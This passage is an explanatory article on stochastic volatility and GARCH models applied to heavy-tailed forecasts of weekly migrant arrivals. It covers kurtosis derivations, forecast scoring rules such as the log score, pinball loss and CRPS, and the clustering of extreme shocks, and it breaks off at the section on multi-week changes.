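# Stochastic volatility and heavy-tailed forecasts of counts and flows

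## What constant-variance and changing-variance models assume

A stochastic volatility (SV) model is a statistical model in which the typical size of random changes, or shocks, itself drifts randomly from one period to the next. Economists developed such models for financial prices, which alternate between quiet and turbulent months. Some demographers now use them for counts and flows of people, such as the number of migrants who arrive by sea in a week. A simpler constant-variance (or homoskedastic) model assumes that shocks have the same typical size in every period. The two kinds of model often give nearly the same best guess for next week but different probabilities of a very large change, which may matter more than the best guess to someone planning reception places or hospital beds.

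### From a count to a log-intensity

The usual starting model for a weekly count y_t, where t numbers the weeks, is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events arriving at a given average rate. It has one parameter, the expected count or intensity λ_t, and its variance equals its mean. A week with an expected count of 1,600 therefore has a standard deviation of 40, and about 95% of such weeks should have counts between 1,520 and 1,680. Real flows vary far more. Zens and Bijak (2025), in *Dynamic Count Models with Flexible Innovation Processes for Irregular Maritime Migration*, analyze weekly sea arrivals in Italy that average 1,607 and range from zero to 15,694. No Poisson distribution with a fixed intensity produces variation that large, so the intensity has to change over time.

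Zens and Bijak let the intensity λ_t vary on the log scale by writing λ_t = exp(z_t), where z_t is the log-intensity. An exponential is always positive, so the model can never forecast a negative flow. Changes in z_t also have proportional effects. Adding 0.1 raises the expected count by about 10%, whether the flow is 50 a week or 5,000, and adding 0.69 doubles it. This suits flows because a change of 500 is ordinary for a route carrying 5,000 people but not for one carrying 50. The model can also handle weeks with no arrivals, because it takes the logarithm of the intensity rather than the count, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

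The log-intensity follows a random walk:

z_t = z_(t−1) + e_t

This week's value is last week's value plus a random change e_t, called the innovation. The model has no trend and no normal level to which the flow returns. Zens and Bijak chose this form because the week-to-week log changes in their data centre on zero. They add that using a process with a weak pull back towards an average would change their conclusions only slightly.

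A storm or a coast guard operation can stop a flow of hundreds a week completely, and the flow can resume a week later at its old level. A zero caused by such a blockage is called a structural zero. Sampling zeros occur when the route is open but the intensity is so low that nobody happens to arrive. To allow for both, the model assumes that the route is open with probability π, in which case the count is Poisson with intensity λ_t. Otherwise the count is zero whatever the intensity. The total probability of a zero is then (1 − π) + π·exp(−λ_t).

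Suppose π, the probability that a week is not blocked, is 0.95. If the expected count is 100, a Poisson zero is practically impossible, so an observed zero is almost certainly structural. If the expected count is 2, the Poisson distribution gives zero 13.5% of the time, and the chance that an observed zero is structural drops to about 28%. Without the switch, the model could fit a blocked week only through a collapse in the log-intensity followed by a rebound. These two very large, spurious innovations would inflate the estimated variance for all the other weeks.

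### Four choices for the innovation

Zens and Bijak compare four distributions for e_t. In the formulas, N(0, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ².

| Innovation | Formula | Calm and turbulent periods |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant variance | e_t ~ N(0, σ²) | None; the typical shock is the same every week |
| Student-t | e_t ~ t_ν(0, σ²) | Large shocks are common but fall at random |
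| Mixture of two normals | e_t ~ N(0, σ²σ_1²) with probability η, otherwise N(0, σ²σ_2²) | Ordinary and wild weeks, in random order |
| Stochastic volatility | e_t ~ N(0, exp(h_t)), with h_t = μ + φ(h_(t−1) − μ) + ξ_t and ξ_t ~ N(0, σ_ξ²) | Calm and turbulent spells that last |

All four are symmetric about zero, so none of them predicts the direction of the next change.

The Student-t distribution looks like the normal in the middle but has heavier tails. The smaller its degrees of freedom, ν, the heavier the tails. A Student-t innovation can be read as a normal innovation whose variance is drawn independently at random each week. The variance therefore changes under this model, but this week's variance doesn't help predict next week's.

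The mixture is a cruder version of the same idea. Suppose that, on average, nine weeks in ten have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other has 0.5. The flow typically moves by about 10% in an ordinary week, but in a volatile one it could easily rise by two thirds or fall by two fifths. After a volatile week, the chance of another is still one in ten.

SV drops that independence. Here h_t is the logarithm of the innovation variance, or log-variance. Kastner (2016), in *Dealing with Stochastic Volatility in Time Series Using the R Package stochvol*, calls μ the level of log-variance, φ its persistence and the standard deviation of its noise (σ_ξ in the table) the volatility of log-variance. With μ = −3.2, the standard deviation of the innovations is usually around 0.2. If h_t rises 1.4 above μ, the variance quadruples and the standard deviation doubles to 0.4. With φ = 0.95, on average half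 of that rise remains after 13 or 14 weeks, so a turbulent spell lasts about a season.

The randomness of h_t gives the shocks heavy tails, and φ makes large shocks cluster. If σ_ξ is zero and h_t stays at μ, the model reduces to the constant-variance model. If φ is zero instead, each week's variance is drawn independently, much as under the Student-t, so the shocks still have heavy tails but no longer cluster.

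A constant-variance model fitted to a series with changing variance estimates a single variance between the extremes. Zens and Bijak simulated a series whose innovation variance moved between low and high, and the constant-variance model estimated an average that was too large for the tranquil periods and too small for the volatile ones.

### SV, GARCH and where they came from

Another family of models also produces calm and turbulent spells, and readers often confuse it with SV. Its name is GARCH, for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity. Carnero, Peña and Ruiz (2001), in *Is Stochastic Volatility More Flexible than GARCH?*, set the two side by side. In the simplest GARCH model the variance of the next shock is

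σ_t² = ω + α·e²_(t−1) + β·σ²_(t−1)

With ω = 0.002, α = 0.1 and β = 0.85, the long-run standard deviation is 0.2. If last week's standard deviation was 0.2 and the shock was 0.6, this week's variance is 0.002 + 0.036 + 0.034 = 0.072, a standard deviation of about 0.27. Anyone who has the parameters and the past shocks can compute the next variance exactly. An SV model adds ξ_t, a random shock to the variance itself. The variance can therefore rise without a large shock beforehand, and forecasters can only estimate it because they can't observe it.

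For this reason, Shephard and Andersen (2008), in *Stochastic Volatility*, do not count ARCH models (the original, simpler form of GARCH) as SV. An ARCH model is easy to fit because it specifies the distribution of the next observation directly. An SV model specifies that distribution only through the hidden variance, which made efficient estimation difficult until the simulation techniques of the 1990s.

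A GARCH model with normal shocks can combine very heavy tails with a weak link between one squared shock and the next only if its volatility is extremely persistent. Carnero and colleagues show that an SV model doesn't need this persistence, because σ_ξ, the size of its volatility shocks, can make the tails heavier at any level of persistence. They think this explains why analysts who fit GARCH to financial returns often have to add a heavy-tailed shock distribution, while normal shocks are usually enough with SV.

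Shephard's *Stochastic volatility* calls the origins of the subject "messy" and gives five accounts of them. One begins with Peter Clark's study of cotton futures prices, *A Subordinated Stochastic Process Model with Finite Variance for Speculative Prices* (1971, published as a journal article in 1973). Clark took two samples of 1,000 daily price changes. Their kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that equals 3 for a normal distribution, was 19 in one and 20 in the other. When he sorted the days by trading volume into groups of 50, the kurtosis within most groups fell to a level consistent with a normal distribution. The heavy tails of the full samples came from combining days with very different trading volumes.

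Clark's model did not include clustering, the tendency of busy days to follow busy days. Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, modelled it by making the variance depend on recent shocks, and found that the variance of British inflation rose substantially in the 1970s. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added past variances to the equation, giving the GARCH model. Stephen Taylor (1982, 1986) instead gave the log-variance its own autoregression with its own noise. To Shephard's knowledge, Taylor's 1982 paper contains the first published SV model with clustering, though an unpublished manuscript by Rosenberg had developed much of it ten years earlier. The count model above applies Taylor's equation to the innovations of the log-intensity, whereas Taylor applied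 it to financial returns.

### How to measure a forecast

Each of these models produces a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible count next week. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) gives two example forecasts. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. Both could be forecasts of the hospital beds needed on a given day. The outcome is 190, far above both forecasts.

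A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling at or below. The 95% quantile is 118 for F and 128 for G, so F gives a 5% chance of an outcome above 118.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall at or below a given forecast quantile. If 90 out of 100 outcomes fall at or below their 95% quantiles, ten exceeded them instead of the expected five, and the upper tail of the forecasts was too thin. Exceedances are rarer at more extreme quantiles. In 250 weekly forecasts, the expected number of exceedances of the 99% quantile is 2.5, and one or five would not be surprising.

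A constant-variance model can have the right overall coverage over ten years if intervals that are too wide in calm years offset intervals that are too narrow in turbulent ones. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, repeat the standard advice to prefer the narrowest forecasts among those whose probabilities match the outcomes.

Scores combine both demands in one number. The three below are all proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

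The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A forecast that gave the outcome 2% scores −3.9, one that gave it 4% scores −3.2, and one that gave it zero probability scores minus infinity. Higher is better here, but Waghmare and Ziegel warn that the literature uses both signs. Log scores add up across weeks, and if two models' totals differ by 10, the higher-scoring model gave the whole observed series about 22,000 times the probability that the other did.

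The pinball loss scores a forecast of a single quantile. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) defines the loss as τ(y − q) when the outcome y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise. Lower is better. Forecast F's 95% quantile of 118 beds gives a loss of 0.95 × 72 = 68.4 when the outcome is 190, but only 0.05 × 58 = 2.9 when the outcome is 60. Each bed above the forecast adds nineteen times as much loss as each bed below it, which is why the 95% quantile minimizes the expected loss.

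The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the distance between the whole predictive distribution and the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of a value at or below x, and 1{y ≤ x} is one if the outcome y is at or below x and zero otherwise. A lower CRPS is better, and it has the same units as the count. If the outcome is 200, a forecast that gives equal chances to 100 and 200 scores 25, while a point forecast of 100 scores 100, its absolute error. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels.

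These measures disagree about the outcome of 190. F has the better log score, −9.37 against −9.69 for G, because it is more spread out and gave the outcome slightly more probability, though both gave it less than one chance in 10,000. G has the better weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS from 23 quantiles, at 87.8 against 103.9 for F, because its quantiles lay nearer to 190. Bracher and colleagues lean towards G in this case, since a planner who followed it would have had more beds ready, but they grant that the log score may suit a setting where a single bad miss has severe consequences. The choice of score matters a good deal when comparing a constant variance with a changing one. Two models that differ mainly beyond the 99% quantile will look almost the same on the CRPS, because the extreme quantiles are a small part of the average, but the log score can separate them sharply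 in the few weeks when something extreme happens.

### Three meanings of "heavy-tailed"

Writers use "heavy-tailed" for at least three different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

The first is excess kurtosis, the amount by which kurtosis exceeds the normal distribution's value of 3. Kurtosis is the fourth moment about the mean divided by the squared variance. The mixture described earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in nine weeks out of ten and 0.5 in the tenth, has a kurtosis of about 16. As Clark noticed with cotton, a distribution like this has more small changes and more large ones than a normal distribution with the same variance.

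People who plan for surges usually use "heavier tails" differently, to mean that outcomes cross a given threshold more often. Zens and Bijak also use the term this way, to say that extreme events occur more often than under a constant-variance model. Whether a distribution has heavier tails in this sense depends on the threshold, so the term is of little use to a planner unless the threshold is stated. Changes of more than one standard deviation, in either direction, are less likely under the same mixture than under a normal distribution of equal variance (13% against 32%). Changes of more than two standard deviations are about equally likely under both, at a little under 5%. Changes of more than three are ten times as likely under the mixture (2.7% against 0.27%).

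In the strictest sense, a heavy tail follows a power law, where the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x. If the power is 3, doubling the threshold divides the chance by eight, however far out one starts. Under a normal distribution, going from two standard deviations to four divides it by about 700. In a power-law tail, the high moments are infinite. Student-t innovations have such a tail, with power ν, and Zens and Bijak keep ν above 3 so that at least the first three moments exist. SV innovations with a stationary, normally distributed log-variance have finite moments of every order, so their tail is not a power law, although their kurtosis can be arbitrarily large.

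In 1963 Benoit Mandelbrot explained the wild changes in speculative prices with a family of power laws that have infinite variance. Clark later proposed the random-variance model as a finite-variance alternative. We would expect high sample kurtosis under either model, so we cannot tell from a high measured kurtosis which one produced the data.

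## Why a changing variance makes extreme outcomes more frequent

Very large changes occur more often under an SV model than under a constant-variance model with the same average innovation variance. The comparison has to hold the average fixed because any model produces more extremes if all its shocks are larger.

### From a varying variance to heavy tails

Let v be the variance of one week's innovation, e. For a given v the innovation is normal with mean zero, so the average of e² is v and the average of e⁴ is 3v². Over many weeks with different variances, the average of e² is therefore E[v] and the average of e⁴ is 3E[v²], where E[·] stands for the average over all weeks. Dividing the fourth moment by the squared variance gives

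kurtosis = 3E[v²] / (E[v])²

If v is the same every week, the ratio is 1 and the kurtosis is 3, as for any normal distribution. Any variation in v makes E[v²] larger than (E[v])², which raises the kurtosis above 3. The difference between these two quantities is Var(v), so the excess kurtosis is 3Var(v)/(E[v])². Javed (2026), in *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures*, derives a general formula for several series at once, in which the mean may shift along with the variance. With one series and a constant mean, this formula reduces to the same expression.

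In most SV models h, the logarithm of v, has a normal distribution. Call its long-run mean m and its long-run variance s². The exponential of a normal variable has simple moments: E[v] = exp(m + s²/2) and E[v²] = exp(2m + 2s²). The mean m cancels in the ratio, which leaves the formula that Carnero and colleagues use:

kurtosis = 3exp(s²)

The kurtosis is 3.9 when s² is 0.25, 4.9 when s² is 0.5, and 8.2 when s² is 1. Moderate changes in the standard deviation of the shocks are enough to produce these values. With s² = 1, the standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.65 of its median in about two thirds of weeks.

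### A worked example

In the simplest case, the innovation variance takes two values, such as 0.5 in 80% of weeks and 3 in the other 20%. The average variance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. The average squared variance is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, so the kurtosis is 3 × 2/1² = 6.

A constant-variance model with the same average variance has normal innovations with variance 1. Both models have a long-run standard deviation (SD) of 1. For thresholds of one to four SDs, the table gives the chance of a larger change in either direction and the average wait between such changes.

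| Change larger than | Chance, constant variance | Chance, changing variance | Average wait, constant | Average wait, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 0.317 | 0.239 | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 2 SD | 0.046 | 0.053 | 22 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 3 SD | 0.0027 | 0.0167 | 7 years | 60 weeks |
| 4 SD | 0.000063 | 0.0042 | 300 years | 239 weeks |

If the log-intensity's innovations have an SD of 0.2, a change of 4 SD multiplies the expected count by 2.2 or cuts it by 55%. A planner who used the constant-variance model would consider a week with such a change practically impossible, but one occurs every four or five years. For increases alone, all the chances are half as large and the waits are twice as long.

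Turbulent weeks account for 93% of changes beyond 2 SD and more than 99% of those beyond 3 SD. The standard deviation in a turbulent week is √3, or 1.73, so a change of 4 is only 2.3 times the standard deviation for that week. Under a normal distribution, changes at least that large occur about 2% of the time. Because one week in five is turbulent, turbulent weeks with such changes make up about 0.4% of all weeks.

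The kurtosis of 6 doesn't determine these chances on its own, because a model with higher kurtosis can produce fewer outcomes beyond a given threshold. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, works through similar two-state mixtures. If the two variances are equally likely, the kurtosis can't rise above 6, however far apart they are. If the high variance occurs once in 1,000 draws, the kurtosis can approach 3,000, which happens when the variance is close to 1,000 on those draws and close to zero otherwise. Changes beyond 4 SD then have a chance of only about 0.0009, less than a quarter of the chance in the table.

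### Why shocks beyond one standard deviation become rarer

Unlike the changes in the other rows of the table, those beyond 1 SD are less common with a changing variance, because most weeks are now calmer than average. In the calm 80% of weeks, the chance of such a change drops from 0.317 to 0.157. It rises to 0.564 in the turbulent 20%, but there are too few of those weeks to offset the drop.

With constant variance, the chance of a change larger than 3 SD is 0.0027, so even if the calm weeks had no such changes, the overall chance would fall by only about 0.002. The turbulent weeks raise it by 0.016. The farther out the threshold, the larger this increase is relative to the reduction from the calm weeks.

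The chance of exceeding a high threshold rises faster as the variance increases, so spreading the variance out around a fixed average raises the average chance. For a low threshold, the chance rises more slowly as the variance increases, and the same spread lowers the average chance. When the variations are small, the effect changes from lowering the chance to raising it at a threshold of √3, or 1.73 SD. In the two-state example, where the variations are large, it changes at about 1.85 SD.

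Taleb divides the bell curve into a peak, two shoulders and two tails. When the standard deviation varies slightly, outcomes in the peak (within 0.66 SD of the centre) and the tails (beyond 2.13 SD) become more likely, and those in the shoulders become less likely. In the two-state example, the boundaries are about 0.73 and 2.5 SD. The share of weeks in the peak rises from 53% to 62% and the share in the tails from 1.2% to 3.0%, while the share in the shoulders falls from 45% to 35%. Someone who watched such a flow for a few months would probably think it steadier than a constant-variance model implies.

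### Persistence decides when the shocks come

The derivation of the kurtosis takes no account of the order in which the variances occur. Shuffling the weeks would leave it unchanged, and for this reason the formula 3exp(s²) contains no separate term for φ, the persistence of the log-variance. The long-run variance of h is

s² = σ_ξ² / (1 − φ²)

where σ_ξ is the standard deviation of the weekly noise in h. Any combination of persistence and noise that gives the same s² also gives the same long-run kurtosis. A kurtosis of 6 needs s² = 0.69. A modeller can get that from φ = 0 with σ_ξ = 0.83, from φ = 0.95 with σ_ξ = 0.26, or from φ = 0.99 with σ_ξ = 0.12.

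Over a long enough record, all three models produce the same share of shocks beyond any threshold and differ only in how the large ones cluster. With φ = 0.99, a rise in the log-variance takes about 69 weeks to shrink by half, five times as long as with φ = 0.95. A ten-year record might therefore contain only a few turbulent spells, and its measured kurtosis could easily be far from 6.

Persistence changes the tail only if it changes s². If φ rises from 0.95 to 0.98 while σ_ξ stays at 0.26, s² rises to 1.7 and the kurtosis to about 17. If φ equals 1, h is itself a random walk and has no long-run variance, so the kurtosis depends on how far ahead one forecasts.

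### The tail next week and the tail in the long run

The chance of 0.0042 in the two-state example is a long-run average. It is the right forecast for next week only if the forecaster has no idea whether the current spell is calm or turbulent, or if the spells have no memory. Suppose instead that a turbulent week follows a turbulent one with probability 0.9 and a calm one with probability 0.025. One week in five is still turbulent, so the long-run chances stay the same. The chances for next week now depend on the state this week:

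| Forecast for next week | Beyond 3 SD | Beyond 4 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 0.0027 | 0.000063 |
| Changing variance, calm this week | 0.0021 | 0.00052 |
| Changing variance, turbulent this week | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| Changing variance, long-run average | 0.0167 | 0.0042 |

After a calm week, a change beyond 3 SD is slightly less likely than under the constant-variance model. Zens and Bijak's statement that extremes are more frequent under SV is therefore true over the long run, if the threshold is high enough, but not in every week. A change beyond 4 SD, however, is still eight times as likely after a calm week as under the constant-variance model, because turbulence may begin the next week.

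The same thing happens when the log-variance is normal. With φ = 0.95 and σ_ξ = 0.26, the long-run kurtosis is 6. A forecaster who knew this week's h exactly would still not know next week's noise in h, so the kurtosis of the forecast would be 3exp(0.26²), or 3.2, which is barely above the normal distribution's 3.

But forecasters don't know this week's h exactly and have to infer it from past shocks. Each shock is a poor guide to the variance, since a small shock can occur in a turbulent week as well as a calm one. Using the logarithm of a squared shock to measure h gives an error variance of about 4.9, seven times the long-run variance of h itself. Averaging over many weeks reduces the error, but h drifts during those weeks. If the estimate of this week's h has an error variance of 0.3, which is realistic for these parameters, the forecast variance of next week's h is 0.95² × 0.3 + 0.26²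 = 0.34, and the kurtosis of the forecast rises to 3exp(0.34), or 4.2.

So about half of the long-run variance of h, 0.34 out of 0.69, remains even in a forecast made one week ahead. The other half comes from differences between calm and turbulent spells that the forecaster can detect. It makes the forecast wider in some weeks and narrower in others, and it contributes to heavy tails only in data pooled across weeks.

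In *Predicting Time-Varying Parameters with Parameter-Driven and Observation-Driven Models*, Koopman, Lucas and Scharth (2012) note that parameter-driven models, such as SV, typically have forecasts with heavier tails than observation-driven models, such as GARCH. The tails are heavier because the forecast of a parameter-driven model is a mixture over all the values that the hidden parameter might have. In an observation-driven model, past data fix that value, so the forecast has the shape the modeller chose for the shocks.

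### An estimated constant variance

A constant-variance forecast can also have heavy tails, because the forecaster doesn't know the true variance. A Bayesian forecaster averages over the values that are plausible given the data. That average is also a variance mixture, so by the algebra above its kurtosis exceeds 3. This raises the question of whether SV adds anything beyond an allowance for estimation error.

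In the constant-variance model of Zens and Bijak, the variance has an inverse-gamma distribution once the forecaster has seen the innovations. Averaging a normal distribution over an inverse-gamma variance gives exactly a Student-t. If forecasters could observe the log-intensity directly, the forecast after T weeks of data would have T + 5 degrees of freedom, with the 5 coming from the prior. After 20 weeks, the forecast would have 25 degrees of freedom, and a change beyond 4 SD would be expected about once in 60 years. After 494 weeks, the length of the Italian series, such a change would be expected about once in 270 years, close to the 300 years for a normal distribution. In the two-state example, the wait for such a change is 239 weeks, however long the record.

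If the variance is constant, every week of data carries the same information about it, so a longer record estimates it more precisely. Under SV, a longer record improves the estimates of μ, φ and σ_ξ, the level, persistence and noise of the log-variance h. But shocks from five years ago carry little information about this week's variance, and new noise enters h every week, so the current variance stays uncertain however long the record is. Estimation error in the SV parameters adds to this uncertainty, but it fades as the record grows.

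A changing variance makes extreme weeks in the flow itself more frequent. If the variance is constant but unknown, the uncertainty widens the forecast, but the shocks are still normal and extreme weeks are still rare.

### Student-t innovations

The same algebra applies to Student-t innovations, whose variance is drawn independently each week. Zens and Bijak write that variance as σ²/ω, where ω has a gamma distribution with mean 1. The kurtosis is then 3(ν − 2)/(ν − 4), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. With six degrees of freedom the kurtosis is 6, and with four or fewer it is infinite. Zens and Bijak's prior distribution for ν starts at 3 and has a mean of 9, so the prior probability of infinite kurtosis is about 15%.

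A Student-t with six degrees of freedom, an SV model with s² = 0.69 and the two-state example all have a kurtosis of 6. If their average variance is 1, their long-run chances of a change beyond 4 SD are 0.0027, 0.0033 and 0.0042. These are fairly close, and all are more than 40 times the chance under a normal distribution. The ranking changes farther out, partly because the Student-t has a power-law tail.

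The Student-t distribution does not depend on what happened in recent weeks, so its chance of an extreme outcome is 0.0027 both in a quiet spring and in the middle of a surge. If turbulence in the real flow persists, the model can match how often extremes occur over ten years and still give the wrong chances in most individual weeks, overstating the risk in calm spells and understating it in turbulent ones.

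### Why GARCH needs heavier-tailed shocks than SV

GARCH also makes the variance change, so over the long run it too produces a mixture with excess kurtosis. With normal shocks, Carnero and colleagues give the kurtosis as

3 + 6α² / (1 − 3α² − 2αβ − β²)

where α is the weight on last week's squared shock and β the weight on last week's variance. The sum α + β measures persistence, as φ does in SV. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.85, the persistence is 0.95 and the kurtosis only 3.8. To reach 6 at the same persistence, α has to rise to 0.156. If it rises above 0.22, the kurtosis becomes infinite even though the variance remains finite. In an SV model with normal noise, any φ between −1 and 1 gives a finite kurtosis.

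Raising α also makes the variance react more strongly to each shock, so a large shock becomes more likely to follow another large shock. An SV modeller can instead raise σ_ξ, which makes the tails heavier without any clustering when φ = 0. By contrast, a GARCH model with normal shocks needs a persistence of at least 0.45 to reach a kurtosis of 6, because a lower persistence would require a negative β.

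Carnero and colleagues compare models with the same kurtosis and nearly the same persistence. They measure the link between successive weeks by the correlation between one squared shock and the next, a quantity that also helps to separate clustering from isolated outliers. For a kurtosis of 6 they obtain:

| Persistence | Correlation of successive squares, GARCH | Correlation of successive squares, SV |
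|---|---|---|
| 0.9165 | 0.343 | 0.178 |
| 0.9798 | 0.276 | 0.194 |
| 0.9950 | 0.239 | 0.199 |
| 0.9999 | 0.204 | 0.200 |

The GARCH column falls towards 0.2 and the SV column rises towards it, but they never cross. More generally, the formulas for the two models imply that, with normal shocks, the correlation at any kurtosis κ is above (κ − 3)/(3(κ − 1)) under GARCH and below it under SV. Which model suits a series therefore depends largely on whether its correlation is above or below this value.

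Financial series mostly fall on the SV side. Malmsten and Teräsvirta (2010), in *Stylized Facts of Financial Time Series and Three Popular Models of Volatility*, plotted the kurtosis and the correlation of 27 heavily traded Stockholm stocks. Only four had combinations that a GARCH model with normal shocks and a persistence below 0.999 could produce. GARCH could produce the observed combinations with Student-t shocks with five or seven degrees of freedom, because heavy-tailed shocks add kurtosis without the variance having to react more.

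The line also explains why SV does worse for one of the Stockholm stocks, Assi D, which had a kurtosis of 5.8 and a correlation of 0.305. At that kurtosis the dividing value is 0.194, so no SV model with normal noise can produce both values. Malmsten and Teräsvirta found that the observed pair lay inside the 90% confidence region of the fitted GARCH model but outside that of the SV model. They conclude that none of the models they studied dominates the others.

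Under SV, unexpected rises in the variance account for many of the surprises, whereas under GARCH a huge shock after a calm spell has to come from the shock distribution itself. Carnero and colleagues fitted both models to twelve daily series of exchange rates and share indices. After they divided each return by its GARCH standard deviation, the results still had heavy tails. For SV, a test rejected normal noise in only four of the twelve series, although some excess kurtosis remained in the others too. Normal noise is therefore not always adequate. They cite Liesenfeld and Jung (2000), who found that SV with normal noise did not reproduce heavy tails together with low correlations of squares. The journal version, *Persistence and Kurtosis in GARCH and Stochastic Volatility Models* (Carnero, 2004), reports the same result for the comparison when the variance responds differently to rises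 and falls.

Heavy-tailed shocks can make a model's tails too heavy. When Carnero and colleagues fitted GARCH with Student-t shocks to twelve series, the estimates for five implied infinite kurtosis, while the kurtosis measured in the data was between 4.4 and 5.9 for all twelve. Observation-driven models can still forecast well. Koopman and colleagues simulated data from parameter-driven models, including models for counts, and made forecasts with score-driven models, a family that includes GARCH. Using the wrong class of model usually raised the mean squared error by less than 1% and never by more than 2.5%, and the results were best when the score-driven model had heavy-tailed shocks. Koopman and colleagues measured error in the hidden parameter, such as the variance or the expected count, so a small increase doesn't guarantee that the forecast probabilities of the rarest outcomes are equally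 accurate.

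## How heavy the tail becomes at longer horizons and on the count scale

The probabilities calculated so far are for a one-week change in the log-intensity. Planners often need forecasts of the number of people months ahead. Both the longer horizon and the conversion from logarithms to counts change the tail.

### The tail of a single shock

In an SV model with normal noise and a normal log-variance h, all moments of the innovations e are finite, so the tail is not a power law. The average of |e|^k is proportional to exp(k²s²/8), where s² is the long-run variance of h.

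The tail is still far heavier than a normal one. Breidt and Davis (1998) derived its shape in *Extremes of Stochastic Volatility Models*. For large x, the leading term in the probability of a shock larger than x is exp(−2(ln x)²/s²). This falls faster than any power of x but more slowly than any exponential such as exp(−x). This rate of decay matters when the forecast is a count.

In the SV model with a kurtosis of 6, the chance of a shock beyond a given threshold falls by a factor of 16 when the threshold doubles from 2 to 4 SD, 83 from 4 to 8 SD, and about 570 from 8 to 16 SD. For a Student-t with six degrees of freedom, which has the same kurtosis, the factors are 18, 42 and 57, and they approach 64 (2⁶) as the threshold keeps doubling. Because its tail falls more slowly beyond 4 SD, the Student-t gives more shocks than SV beyond 8 SD (a probability of 0.000065 against 0.000040), even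 though it gives slightly fewer beyond 4 SD.

Statisticians also classify tails by how the largest value in a long sample behaves. With a power-law tail, the suitably rescaled maximum follows a Fréchet distribution, which also has a power-law tail. With a normal or exponential tail, it follows the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is exponential. Breidt and Davis proved that the maximum of the log squared shocks follows the Gumbel law under SV, for almost any pattern of persistence in h. Klüppelberg and Lindner, in *Extremes of Random Volatility Models*, state the same result for the shocks themselves. The limit is at best a rough guide for records of ordinary length. When Breidt and Davis simulated the maxima of 1,000 consecutive shocks, the fit depended on the persistence of h and worsened as s² shrank.

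GARCH does produce a power law, even with normal shocks. Klüppelberg and Lindner give its power κ as the solution of

E[(αε² + β)^(κ/2)] = 1

where ε is the standardized shock. With α = 0.156 and β = 0.794, which give a kurtosis of 6, κ is about 5.5, so the fifth absolute moment is finite and the sixth is infinite. An SV model also has a power-law tail if its noise is Student-t instead of normal.

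The type of tail a model has can depend on details that no one could detect from any record. *Modeling Randomly Walking Volatility with Chained Gamma Distributions* (Zhang, Niu and Zhou, 2022) replaces the normal steps of a random-walk log-variance with slightly heavier-tailed ones. The paper's formula for the steps implies that the next shock has a power-law tail. But if the steps have a variance of 0.1, the power is about 41, so doubling a remote threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by about two trillion, and the power law makes practically no difference to forecasts.

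### Clusters that disappear at extreme thresholds

Large shocks cluster under both SV and GARCH, but in theory the two models differ at extreme thresholds. The usual measure of this clustering is the extremal index θ, which is at most 1. Klüppelberg and Lindner interpret 1/θ as the average size of a cluster of extreme values. The index is below 1 for GARCH but exactly 1 for a standard SV model, so the most extreme shocks in the SV model occur singly, however persistent h is.

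The following table shows how this fits with the visible clustering. It uses the SV model with a kurtosis of 6 and φ = 0.95.

| Change larger than | Average wait | Chance in any week | Chance in the week after such a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 19 weeks | 5.4% | 17% |
| 4 SD | 6 years | 0.33% | 6% |
| 8 SD | 480 years | 0.004% | 2% |
| 16 SD | 275,000 years | 0.000007% | 0.5% |

The last column falls towards zero, as an extremal index of 1 requires. A shock of 16 SD usually needs both an extremely high variance and a large noise draw. By the following week h has usually begun to drift back, and even a small decline makes a second shock of that size unlikely. Yet at 4 SD, about the largest change that a ten-year record is likely to contain, a second large change is still 19 times as likely as in an ordinary week.

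Under GARCH, the last column would level off above zero. With α = 0.156, a shock of size x raises the next week's variance to at least 0.156x², so the standard deviation is at least 0.39x. The next shock is then larger than x whenever the noise is more than about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so the chance of a larger shock is at least 1.1% however large x is.

Janssen and Drees (2016), in *A stochastic volatility model with flexible extremal dependence structure*, illustrate how hard the difference is to see. They simulated 2,000 days from an SV model with Student-t noise and from a GARCH model, both fitted to the same S&P 500 returns. At a threshold of 3%, roughly the 99% quantile, the SV series still had strong clusters. They conclude that clusters of large losses in real returns don't rule out SV. Navarette-Ancona and Tawn (2000), in *A comparison of methods for estimating the extremal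 index*, also consider an index that depends on the threshold, because the limiting index may be a poor guide to the levels that matter in practice.

Janssen and Drees think standard SV models make joint extremes too rare. In such models with heavy-tailed noise, if an extreme shock in a given week has probability p, the probability of extreme shocks in two given weeks is of order p², as if they were independent. Under GARCH, it is of order p. Financial returns often seem to fall between the two, and Janssen and Drees build an SV model that can reproduce this by giving the volatility a heavier tail than the noise.

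Mikosch and Rezapour (2013), in *Stochastic volatility models with possible extremal clustering*, also make the volatility the source of the power-law tail, so extreme shocks cluster if extreme volatilities do. They find clusters when a power of the volatility follows an autoregression with random coefficients, or when the volatility is a power of the absolute value of a heavy-tailed moving average. They find no clusters when the log-volatility is an ordinary autoregression, even if its noise is heavy-tailed enough to give the volatility a power-law tail. For most planners, a good estimate of φ matters more than the choice among these variants, because φ largely determines clustering at thresholds the flow might actually cross.

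### Changes over several weeks

The change in the log-intensity over k weeks is the sum of k innovations. For given variances, this sum is normal, and its variance V is the sum of the weekly variances. The earlier algebra therefore applies with V in place of v:

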